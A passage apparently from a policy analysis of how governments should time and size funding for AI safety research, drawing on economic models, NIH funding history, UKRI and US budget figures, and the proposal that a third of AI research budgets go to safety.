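| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 28% | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 56% | 1.18 | 0.90 |

When early work doesn't help late work at all, the government should keep all the money for later if (1 − *q*) × *m* is above 1 and spend it all now if it is below 1. With *m* at 3, the better choice switches from waiting to spending now when *q* passes two thirds. When early work does help, dividing the money is usually better, but the help has to be fairly large. With *q* at 0.4, the government should spend nothing early unless *g* is above about 0.44. As long as late money is worth more than early money on average, the best early share stays below half however large *g* becomes, because early research can't improve late research that nobody has the money to do.

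Hanson's case for delay is that *m* is large and that a warning will come in time, which keeps *q* small. The nearsightedness Ord describes also makes *m* large, perhaps above 10 for specific research in 2014, while the groundwork he favoured has a high *g*. Serial depth raises both *q* and *g*, because late research is more likely to miss the deadline and depends on earlier stages. People who expect dangerous AI soon assign a high *q*. Two people can agree that the methods are immature and that the danger is serious, but reach opposite conclusions because one expects tools to improve faster.

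Very little evidence supports any particular *g*. One hint is that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did worse without a survey of earlier work, though only in a single trial.

The example leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions matter more than the variables it includes. It treats the hundredth million as just as useful as the first. If the results in each period grew with the square root of the money instead, the best early share with *q* at 0.4 would be 24 per cent even with *g* at zero, because the first few grants would do the most good. Returns diminish in roughly this way when a field can absorb only so much money. The example also assumes early research always arrives in time, which exaggerates its value. It ignores displacement, the harm from officials trusting a weak test, and the reactions of companies and charities, which might cut their own spending if the state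 spent more. Finally, it assumes the government can save the money it doesn't spend, which a British department mostly can't do.

### Option value works in both directions

W4, the claim that waiting has option value, is right that a government that hasn't committed itself can choose better later. Suppose three approaches look equally promising but only one will work. A government that backs one today has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. If it will know which one works in five years, waiting makes its money three times as productive, which is one way to get *m* = 3.

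However, somebody has to try all three approaches to find the answer. If nobody does, the government will face the same choice in five years with the same one chance in three, and *m* will be 1 instead of 3. Small trials of each approach would cost part of the budget now but buy option value, because the government could then put the rest into the one that works. If it doesn't fund the trials, it may have no options to choose between.

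Waiting can also remove options. Being able to expand a field next year is worth little if its researchers have left for other jobs by then, and worth nothing if the expansion comes only after a disaster. Small, varied commitments that are easy to end, such as short grants for competing approaches, preserve the most choice. W4 is therefore a good objection to a large early programme with a fixed agenda, but it comes close to supporting a small one that tries several approaches.

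### A date that nobody controls

Forecasters disagree too much for anyone to settle on a single value of *q*. Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will match people at most kinds of work range from the next few years to mid-century or later. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence is too weak to pin down the date, and that people should plan their whole portfolio of work around that uncertainty.

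Suppose the late money would start in 2030 and take five years to produce results. A minister who expected dangerous AI by about 2030 might put *q* at 0.9, and one who expected it around 2050 might put it at 0.2. A third who gave equal weight to both views should use the average, 0.55. With *m* at 3, she would spend none of the budget early if *g* were 0, 24 per cent if it were 0.5, and 37 per cent if it were 1. She can set a budget without deciding which forecast is right, as long as she has a view on how much early work helps.

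Funding planned for later can fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to AI. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a study of how charitable funders should time their spending, recommends in its subtitle that they spend more now. It counted the FTX Foundation among the crucial funders, but the foundation's money disappeared when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. A government's promise to spend more after the next election can disappear almost as easily.

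Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company, companies in democracies to adopt common limits, and democracies then to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He doesn't want development to stop. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use the time to advance alignment.

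Amodei also calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he's right, researchers no longer have to wait for relevant systems to study, and *m* should be lower than it was when Ord and Hanson argued for delay. He has commercial interests, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and a slowdown that applied to everyone would also restrain its rivals. But outside researchers can at least partly check his claim about insight by seeing how much they learn from the models they have.

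In the two-period example, a slowdown that cut *q* from 0.7 to 0.4 would raise the best achievable value from 1.18 to 1.94 when *g* is 1, a much larger gain than the government could get by dividing its budget better. The slowdown would also cut the best early share from 56 to 28 per cent, so it might seem a reason for governments to wait.

A short slowdown in AI development is a reason to have researchers ready beforehand. If a scheme like the Alignment Project opened on the first day of a one-year slowdown, took several months to choose its projects and gave two-year grants, most of its results would arrive more than a year after the slowdown ended. Only researchers who already had money, equipment and a question to work on could make good use of the extra time.

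Other supporters of a slowdown think one or two years would be far too short. Amodei set out principles for legislation in a second essay that November, and Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development now while governments negotiated one.

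Amodei and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagree partly about what kind of problem alignment is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as a belief that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks that even Anthropic's standards fall badly short. If Amodei is right, a couple of well-used years might be enough, and money for testing and engineering would do the most good. If alignment needs discoveries that nobody has made, a short slowdown can't be counted on to produce them, and basic research should start as early as possible.

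### Gan's case for doing safety work early

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks a related question about compute instead of public money. Suppose a leading AI company goes through 18 months of very rapid progress, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. It starts with 50 per cent of its compute on improving its models, 5 per cent on safety and 45 per cent on serving customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI, but may not deprive customers of more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over those months, or delay any advance by more than a year.

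Running a capable model is dangerous for as long as it runs, and each further advance adds some danger however slowly it comes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both:

danger per month = (danger from the current model + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Each increase of about 0.7 in *S* therefore halves all later danger. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where *H* is the total danger over the whole period. In Gan's starting case the probability is 75 per cent, so *H* is about 1.39.

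If the company uses a constant 14.8 per cent of its compute for safety and takes the extra from customers, the probability falls to 57.7 per cent. For the same total loss to customers, it can use 25.8 per cent for safety until 30 per cent of the capability gains have been made, then return to 5 per cent. That lowers the probability to 52.1 per cent, and a schedule with twelve steps lowers it to 51.0 per cent. Better timing alone therefore lowers the probability by nearly seven percentage points. Early safety work helps more because its findings protect against more of the danger still to come, and because customers lose less when the company diverts compute while it has little of it and its models are weaker.

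This result depends on how fast safety research becomes more productive, the counterpart of *m*. Gan's main case holds productivity constant, which leaves out much of the argument for waiting. To reverse the result, productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 per cent a month, or nearly double every year. If it rose steadily with capability, it would have to more than triple over the period, and even that might not be enough. The main case also assumes that safety knowledge never becomes obsolete and that the danger ends once AI reaches the top-expert level. When Gan lets some danger continue after that point, early safety work still has the advantage, but a smaller one.

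Another assumption is that what a company learns depends on the share of its compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. A company would then learn as much from 5 per cent of a small stock as from 5 per cent of a stock ten times as large, which makes early work seem to need little compute. If learning grew with the square root of the company's total compute, this part of early work's advantage would disappear, leaving only the benefits of protecting against more of the danger and of taking compute before the models improve.

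Gan takes the 75 per cent starting probability of disaster from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present it as an estimate of the real danger. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that probability to 40 per cent. If present methods are less productive than that, the gains would be smaller. With a starting probability of 25 per cent, the best schedule lowers it to about 14 per cent, so the case for early work doesn't depend on believing that disaster is nearly certain.

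In the model, a company that improves its AI models more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but also spends longer running each dangerous model. Near Gan's main policy, devoting less compute to capability research, with no other change, reduces the danger only if safety research is at least about 16 per cent as productive as the main case assumes. Below that, the longer exposure outweighs the extra learning. Amodei's argument therefore depends on his condition that researchers use the extra time well.

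Where the extra safety compute should come from depends largely on how much compute customers could use once the rapid progress ended. If they could use nearly all of it, they would lose a lot from delay, and in the main case taking the compute from customers during the period of rapid progress does less harm. If they couldn't, some should come from capability research as well. When capability research uses more than 64 per cent of compute, taking compute from it does less harm in either case. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That includes free users and internal work, so the company's research share could be below 64 per cent.

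Gan's most relevant result for a government concerns a regulator that has to fix the shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. The analysis covers 13 different assumptions about the research. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, fixing the shares early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with knowing how well the research works and choosing from the same set of rules. Waiting to find out therefore has very little option value in those cases. However, the comparison covers a limited range, and a well-chosen rule can still be unsafe. In one case where danger continues after the period ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

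Ignorance does more harm when safety research also speeds up capabilities, with a loss of up to 5.9 percentage points on the same budget. Knowing in advance whether the research has this effect would remove that loss, but knowing whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it. A government could therefore ask applicants how their work might make models more capable, and pay an independent reviewer to check their answers.

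## Whether earmarks take money and people from established research

The case for starting early assumes that the benefits of an earmark outweigh the losses to other research. Other researchers may lose money, staff or computing time, and they can lose one of these without losing the others. A finance ministry can add money to a budget within weeks, but universities need years to train more researchers, and a supercomputer has a fixed number of hours to share among projects each year. A government could therefore pay for AI safety research entirely with new money and still leave a cybersecurity laboratory short of staff.

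### The same £50 million at different prices

Suppose a government spends £1,000 million on established research this year and reserves £50 million for AI safety research next year. The loss to other research depends on what the earmark does to the total:

displacement = earmark − (total with the earmark − total without it)

The part in brackets is the additional money. The table gives next year's figures in millions of pounds.

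| What the finance ministry does | Total without the earmark | Total with it | Left for established research | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the full £50m | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Adds £20m | 1,000 | 1,020 | 970 | 30 |
| Keeps the total fixed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Uses a rise it had already planned | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 50 |

The top and bottom rows would look identical in the published accounts. In both, the total rises by £50 million and established research keeps its £1,000 million. But in the bottom row, established research would have had £1,050 million without the earmark, so the earmark costs it the whole £50 million. The rows differ only in what the total would have been without the earmark, which nobody can observe because a finance ministry publishes only the budget it chose.

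The usual comparison, between the new budget and last year's, fails when the categories change. According to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), UKRI's figures from 2026/27 include programmes it manages for DSIT, but its 2025/26 figure does not, so part of the apparent rise between those years is a change in bookkeeping. UKRI itself warns that its new allocations are not directly comparable with its earlier budgets, including those for particular subjects.

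An earmark takes less from other fields, and adds less safety research, if part of it pays for work that would have been funded anyway. If research councils would have spent £10 million of the £1,000 million on alignment without the £50 million earmark, and the earmark takes over those projects, a fixed total leaves established research £40 million worse off instead of £50 million. The earmark then also funds only £40 million of new safety research.

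The Campaign for Science and Engineering reports DSIT's estimate that £1 of public civil research brings an average of £8 in net economic benefits over the long term. At that rate, displacing £50 million of research would forgo £400 million in benefits. But a council that has to save money would probably drop the proposals its reviewers ranked lowest, and those may be worth much less than the average. The last £10 million of an earmark may likewise buy weaker AI safety research than the first.

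### Scarce researchers and higher pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that part of any increase in research spending goes to higher pay, because salaries make up most of the cost and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. If a budget grows by 10 per cent and pay rises by 5 per cent, the government gets only about 5 per cent more researchers.

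Goolsbee, an economist, found in US survey data on the wages of scientific staff that government research spending raised pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was often related to defence. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an account of the study, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same increases. A general boom in engineering would presumably have raised their pay too, so the difference supports the view that government spending caused the increases.

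He concluded that conventional estimates of the benefits of research spending could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme credited with £150 million of benefits might have produced only £100 million to £115 million. Firms that got no federal money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research of their own. Public funding can therefore displace other research even when no money moves between public budgets.

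This applies only partly to AI. The supply of people who can run a good interpretability experiment is also slow to grow. But the federal government was a dominant buyer of defence research, whereas AI companies set the going rate for machine-learning researchers. AISI's £60 million a year is very unlikely to raise pay across that market. The more realistic risk is that AISI can't match the companies' offers, or that it hires people already working on safety at a company or university. Hiring a safety researcher from a company takes nobody from established research, but it adds less to safety research than AISI's headcount suggests.

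### The price of a new subject

An earmark could also draw people from other fields if they are willing to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured that willingness among scientists who could apply for targeted NIH grants. In a typical competition, the NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

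Myers explained the study for a wider audience in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subject, using the money on offer, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and whether the scientist applied. If people regularly ignore a large grant on a fairly distant topic, the move must be hard for them. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million before making a 30 per cent change in subject, a common size of change in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. An earlier version of the paper,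 whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a fairly small change would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

Whether scientists applied for a grant depended far more on how similar their work was to its topic than on money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity raised a scientist's chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. So a targeted grant mostly attracts scientists already working on similar topics.

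If the same were true in AI, an earmark for safety would take few people from chemistry or medicine. It would draw applicants mainly from machine learning, security and software verification, and some of them would barely have to change their work. The average Alignment Project award of about £450,000 is far below $4 million, so the scheme would mostly attract people already close to the subject. Many would also return to their old topics when the grants ended, which would reduce both the loss to their original fields and the lasting gain to AI safety.

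Computer scientists may find it easier to change subjects than biologists. A biologist may need new equipment, samples and collaborators, while somebody who trains image-recognition models can test a language model for flattery with mostly the same tools. AI safety is also a much broader subject than brain tumours in children. On the other hand, a young academic may hesitate to enter a field where reviewers can't agree on what good work looks like. Myers's dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to AI, but researchers in the nearest fields will probably still be the first to apply.

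In the published paper, however, he concludes that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. In the 2018 version, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked about equal. But if an earmark attracts unusually productive people, their old subjects lose them, and a funder who counts only the papers the earmark produces will miss that loss.

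### How fast a field can grow

The clearest warning about giving a field more money than it can absorb comes from medicine. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines what happened when the US government doubled the NIH's budget, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, the budget rose 66 per cent. It then grew by 3 per cent in 2004, by 2.2 per cent in 2005 and not at all in the next two years. By 2007 it had lost 10.9 per cent of its real value.

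The extra money had no obvious effect on how much scientists published. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising, but not much faster after 1999 than before. Biology and medicine had no larger share of the country's scientific articles in 2005 than in 1995, although their share of the basic research budget had risen. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that they can't say what would have happened without the doubling, and that the papers may have got better. They think the evidence fits the view that slower budget growth would have produced more science for the same money.

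Researchers had the most trouble after the growth stopped.

| NIH grants for individual scientists' projects | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from potential first-time winners | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from scientists with earlier NIH grants | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

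Applications kept rising while the number of awards fell. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, their summary of the study in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the two economists explain that scientists who feared losing their laboratories submitted several proposals. A rush of applications can therefore reflect scarce money, which is another reason to treat the roughly 800 applications to the Alignment Project as a sign of demand, not quality.

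Young researchers suffered most of the harm. Laboratories had used the money to hire postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate and a temporary contract), while the number of scientists running their own projects barely changed. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number in the 2000s to find posts in academic research.

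They explain the problem with a model that economists normally use for investment in machinery. This year's researchers are last year's, minus those who leave, plus the newcomers:

researchers this year = newcomers + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5 per cent leave each year, and a government wants 2,000 within five years. At a steady rate of growth, the field needs about 200 newcomers in the first year and about 345 in the fifth. Once it has 2,000 people, it needs only 100 newcomers a year to stay that size, so openings for young researchers fall by more than two thirds even though nobody has cut the budget. If the field takes twenty years to double, the last year of growth needs about 165 newcomers, and the fall to 100 is much easier to manage.

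Fast growth is also more disruptive than gradual growth. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that setting up five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened in a year, opening five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes five in total. The true increase may be less steep, but hiring, training and moving equipment all take time from experienced people, who are scarce in a young field.

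AI safety researchers have better prospects outside universities than most biologists do, so the end of a funding boom would probably hurt them less. It could be worse for the field, because researchers who join a company's product team may not come back. AISI's annual £60 million is tiny compared with the NIH's budget, and even a large percentage increase could involve only a few hundred people. The warning applies most strongly to a government that announces a big sum for AI safety and spends it within a year or two. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that funding in such cases should grow gradually to a level the government can sustain, with extra money to support laboratories when growth slows.

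Much of the NIH's growth in postdocs came from scientists born abroad, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. Displacement can therefore cross borders. When a British institute hires a specialist from Canada, Britain seems to gain a researcher without taking one from its own research, but for the world the hire is mostly a transfer unless the specialist does better work in Britain.

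Other fields suffer more when they lose money suddenly. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, followed NIH-funded laboratories whose grants had lapsed while they waited for a renewal. In the two years around the delay, they spent over 20 per cent less than usual in an average month, and over 90 per cent less in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff, and laboratories with other grants cut less. An earmark that caused similar short funding gaps in established research could do damage out of proportion to the sum, because a laboratory may not be able to rehire staff it has let go.

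But scientists who miss out on a grant may still do the research. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a comparison by Jacob and Lefgren of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning had only a small effect on how much a scientist published, perhaps because many of those who missed out found money elsewhere. AISI could check whether the same is true in its field, at little cost, by following the applicants who just missed an Alignment Project award.

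### Computing equipment

Computing time is easier to count than people, but a cash budget doesn't show when an earmark takes it from other users. A machine with 1,000 processors offers 8.76 million processor-hours a year. If its owner reserves 5 per cent for AI safety, other users lose up to 438,000 of those hours. They lose nothing if at least that much time would have gone unused, but if there is already a queue, nearly every reserved hour delays someone else's work.

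How much computing time safety researchers need depends heavily on the project. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers used only about 75 chip-hours of training on each alignment failure, not counting the computing used by the agents themselves. Other users would hardly notice that, but they would notice the retraining of a very large model to study the effects of alignment training.

If an earmark pays for its own chips, its researchers avoid the queue. AISI buys too few chips to raise the world price, but the money for them may come from a budget for other equipment. UKRI says it is changing how it funds other infrastructure because of its emphasis on digital infrastructure. It is tapering a general fund for research equipment and buildings in 2026/27. From the following year, that fund will focus on keeping existing facilities running, and universities will have to compete for money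 for new equipment.

This is unusually direct evidence of a link, since funders seldom name the priority that led to a change elsewhere. But it doesn't show how much money moved from microscopes to computers. The new computers also won't serve only AI research, since the £750 million for a national supercomputing service at Edinburgh will support many sciences.

### Britain's research budget

AISI's budget in 2025/26 was £66 million, equivalent to about 0.75 per cent of UKRI's £8,811 million. If UKRI had paid for AISI by cutting all its activities by the same proportion, each would have lost that percentage of its funding.

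A small earmark can do serious harm if all the money comes from one neighbouring field. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council has £292 million for applicant-led research in 2026/27. Taking AISI's £60 million from that budget would cut it by a fifth, and the loss would fall on computer scientists and engineers whose work AI safety draws on. The Economic and Social Research Council has only £66 million for all its applicant-led research. Nothing suggests that DSIT took AISI's money from either council.

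UKRI's plans show how a larger reallocation works. Nearly all of the AI spending in them is for AI in general, not for safety. One of the six priorities in UKRI's AI strategy is responsible and trustworthy AI, and the others include skills, economic growth and the use of AI in research. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

| UKRI spending | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted AI programmes | 244 | 524 | +115% |
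| Life sciences, as a government priority | 286 | 234 | −18% |
| Wider priorities, such as climate adaptation, space and food | 651 | 510 | −22% |
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
| Applicant-led part of curiosity-driven research | 815 | 866 | +6% |
| UKRI total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |

AI gets £280 million, or 37 per cent, of the £766 million increase, although it starts with less than 3 per cent of the budget. Everything else grows by 5.4 per cent in cash. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, prices would rise by 6.1 per cent, so the rest of UKRI's work would lose a little under 1 per cent of its purchasing power. UKRI can therefore more than double its AI spending without a visible cut to research as a whole. As in the bottom row of the worked example, the loss to other fields is mostly growth they might have had.

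Some subjects lose cash, but the figures don't show that AI is the reason. Some of UKRI's life sciences programmes may have been due to end anyway. Funding for curiosity-driven research falls slightly, partly because UKRI is moving some university funding to other headings. With inflation at 2 per cent, the curiosity-driven budget as a whole would still be worth about 6 per cent less, while the applicant-led part would roughly keep its value.

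Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reports that physicists were worried. Paul Howarth, then president-elect of the Institute of Physics, welcomed the ambition but warned against hasty cuts to early-stage research that brings no immediate reward. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* (2026) also lists cost reductions at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds particle physics, astronomy and large shared facilities. Attributing those savings to AI would require evidence that UKRI would otherwise have given the money to physics. Energy prices or exchange rates can also leave a council with big machines and international subscriptions short of money, and the council's applicant-led budget rises from £83 million to £90 million over the period.

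### The American plan to move $5 billion

The United States is a plainer case of reallocation, though the money is again for AI in general rather than for safety. The White House has promised $5 billion for the use of AI in science. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that this would come from the NSF, NASA and other federal agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities under the Genesis Mission, a programme to extend American dominance in AI.

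When the total budget is shrinking, an earmark taken from existing agencies can't add money unless those agencies would have been cut more deeply without it. Other research could still lose less than $5 billion, because the earmark could cover some existing or planned work. An agency that already pays for AI models of the climate, for example, might count them towards its share. A chemist who uses AI might win one of the new awards for a project that the NSF would have funded anyway.

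Duffy and Elbaum (2025), in *Trump’s 'Big, Beautiful' Blunder on AI*, criticised an earlier budget that protected AI research while cutting the rest of the NSF. They argued that AI depends on research outside the field, such as data management, cybersecurity, programming languages and software engineering. University researchers had worked on neural networks for decades while many others dismissed them. The article is an opinion piece, and Elbaum is a software engineer whose field stood to lose funding. But the argument applies at least as well to AI safety, which uses methods from software verification, security and statistics. An earmark that takes money from those subjects may weaken the research it was meant to support.

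Displacement can also be severe inside a small agency. Suppose Congress doubled CAISI's funding to $20 million, the sum in one of the House bills, but kept its parent agency's AI research budget at $55 million. Funding for the agency's other AI research would then fall by 22 per cent, from $45 million to $35 million. The cut would probably hit people working on reliability and measurement, who are CAISI's closest colleagues.

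### Discrimination and other present harms

Some critics worry more about research on the harm AI already does than about chemistry or physics. They argue that a system that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race is hurting people now, while loss of control over AI may never happen. On this view, earmarks for extreme risks would take money, researchers and officials' attention from people with a stronger claim to them. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related argument in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They thought the technical agenda for AI safety was too narrow and wanted researchers to study AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.

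The objection is strongest where the definition of safety excludes discrimination. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, tied an area's importance to preventing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. A biased hiring system could harm thousands of people without reaching either threshold, so a fund that used those thresholds would seldom support research on it. Ministers' attention is also limited. A minister with one meeting a month on AI can spend it on hiring software or on rogue agents, and more research funding would not give the minister more time.

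The usual reply is that the two kinds of research share many methods. An evaluator needs representative test cases, a valid score and a check that the result holds in real use, whether she is testing for different treatment of women and men or for deception of users. Comparing a trained network with a randomised copy can expose a false finding about racial bias as easily as one about deception. Money for better evaluation methods could therefore help both kinds of research.

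Safety research and discrimination research share some methods, but the overlap is limited. A researcher who studies hiring discrimination needs to understand employment law and have access to employers' records and rejected applicants. Testing whether a model can attack a computer network won't provide that knowledge or access. So although the shared methods are a good reason to think safety funding has some use against present harms, they do little to answer the claim that discrimination research is underfunded.

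There is little evidence of actual transfers between research on AI's present harms and AI safety research. The closest British example is ministers' decision to keep AISI from working on bias. That removed one possible source of support for research on discrimination, but it narrowed the institute's subject without moving a budget from one field to the other. The decision also came with a turn towards national security, so it is hard to attribute to worries about a distant catastrophe. UKRI's arts and humanities council has placed researchers inside government departments and the communications regulator, Ofcom, to work on AI regulation, safety, intellectual property and public trust. At least some research on present harms has therefore continued alongside AISI, though this doesn't prove that it gets enough money.

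## How much to reserve, and whether to fix it as a percentage

People who support a ring-fence for AI safety research have to defend a figure, because a reserve of £500 million can do much harm to other fields, while one of £5 million can't, even if the money achieves nothing. Some ask for a percentage of all AI research money. Others add up the cost of a list of tasks, or work out how much harm the research would have to prevent to pay for itself. Outside AI, Congress set a percentage for the ethics of genome science but declined to set one for the safety of nanotechnology.

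### A third of all AI research

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper had 25 authors, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and *Science* published it in May 2024. Bengio and several co-authors also attended a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists near Oxford in October 2023, where participants repeated the figure in a joint statement.

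Bengio and colleagues began their argument with an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. Companies can make models more capable by using more computing power, but they thought that this alone would not make a model honest or show what it was doing inside, so new methods were needed. Because few people had looked for them, they thought more research might well make progress, though they admitted that they didn't know whether technical work could solve the problems in time. They also thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

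These are reasons to spend a good deal more than 1 to 3 per cent, but they don't favour a third over a tenth or a half. The figure of a third is more a statement of priorities than an estimate of what the research needs. Bengio and colleagues described it as comparable to what the same organisations spend on making AI more capable, which can be true only if roughly another third goes on neither, for example on applying existing AI to medicine.

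The field would also take a long time to use so much money. If 2 per cent of AI researchers work on safety and 33 per cent are needed, the field has to grow about sixteenfold even if the total number of AI researchers stays the same. That would take about eight years if the field doubled every two years, and few fields that depend on doctorates grow so fast. A government that imposed the full third next year would have to fund weak proposals, leave money unspent or define safety loosely enough to include other work.

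### A third of what?

UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to programmes aimed directly at AI between 2026 and 2030. A third of that is about £533 million, or £133 million a year on average. The size of a one-third share varies considerably with what counts as AI research, because UKRI also funds a good deal of AI work from the rest of its budget, and some of the spending in its AI strategy is for computers that other sciences will use.

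| What counts as the AI budget | Four-year total | One third |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI's targeted AI programmes | £1,600m | £533m |
| Targeted programmes, without £286m for computing | £1,314m | £438m |
| Targeted programmes, without computing or £137m for AI in science | £1,177m | £392m |
| Targeted programmes plus AISI, including its top-up | £1,960m | £653m |
| Targeted programmes plus £1 billion of other AI work at UKRI | £2,600m | £867m |

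The £1 billion in the bottom row is a guess, and the smaller totals are right only if the £1.6 billion includes the computing and science money. Even so, a minister could cut the reserve by a quarter or raise it by more than half without changing the percentage.

The definition of safety matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues included robustness, interpretability, evaluation and the reduction of bias, but also "resilience", meaning tools that detect and defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence operations. On that definition, Britain could count the £295 million that its October 2026 Budget gave to biosecurity, the cyber shield and the protection of critical infrastructure, although most of that money does little to make AI systems themselves safer. Adding it to AISI's £360 million would give £655 million of "safety" spending by 2030, if all of it arrives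 by then. A third of the enlarged AI budget would be £752 million, so UKRI would have to find less than £100 million. If the definition covered only alignment, interpretability and evaluation, and excluded AISI's routine testing, UKRI would have to find several times as much.

American figures are equally sensitive to definitions. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. A third of that would be $1.1 billion, about 110 times CAISI's appropriation. However, *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NSF grants, found that robustness already received about 6 per cent of the agency's AI funding, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. If the categories don't overlap, the NSF was spending about 10 per cent on subjects that Bengio and colleagues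 would count as safety research, well above the 1 to 3 per cent they gave for publications. The two figures measure different things, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in how each analysis defined safety.

A percentage has another drawback when the larger budget is growing fast, because safety funding has to grow just as fast. UKRI's targeted AI spending will more than double between 2026/27 and 2029/30, so a third of it would rise from £81 million to £175 million, or by 29 per cent a year. If UKRI's AI budget then levelled off, young safety researchers would face the same sudden shortage of openings that biologists faced after the NIH doubling. The problem is worse inside companies. In Gan's model of a leading developer, computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent share for safety doubles too, even if researchers don't have twice as many good experiments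 to run.

### Pricing a list of tasks

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated how many people CAISI would need for each of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. The institute talked to staff at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with those of bodies such as AISI. It estimated that each specialist would cost about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary.

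| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2m |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32m |
| Total | $84m |

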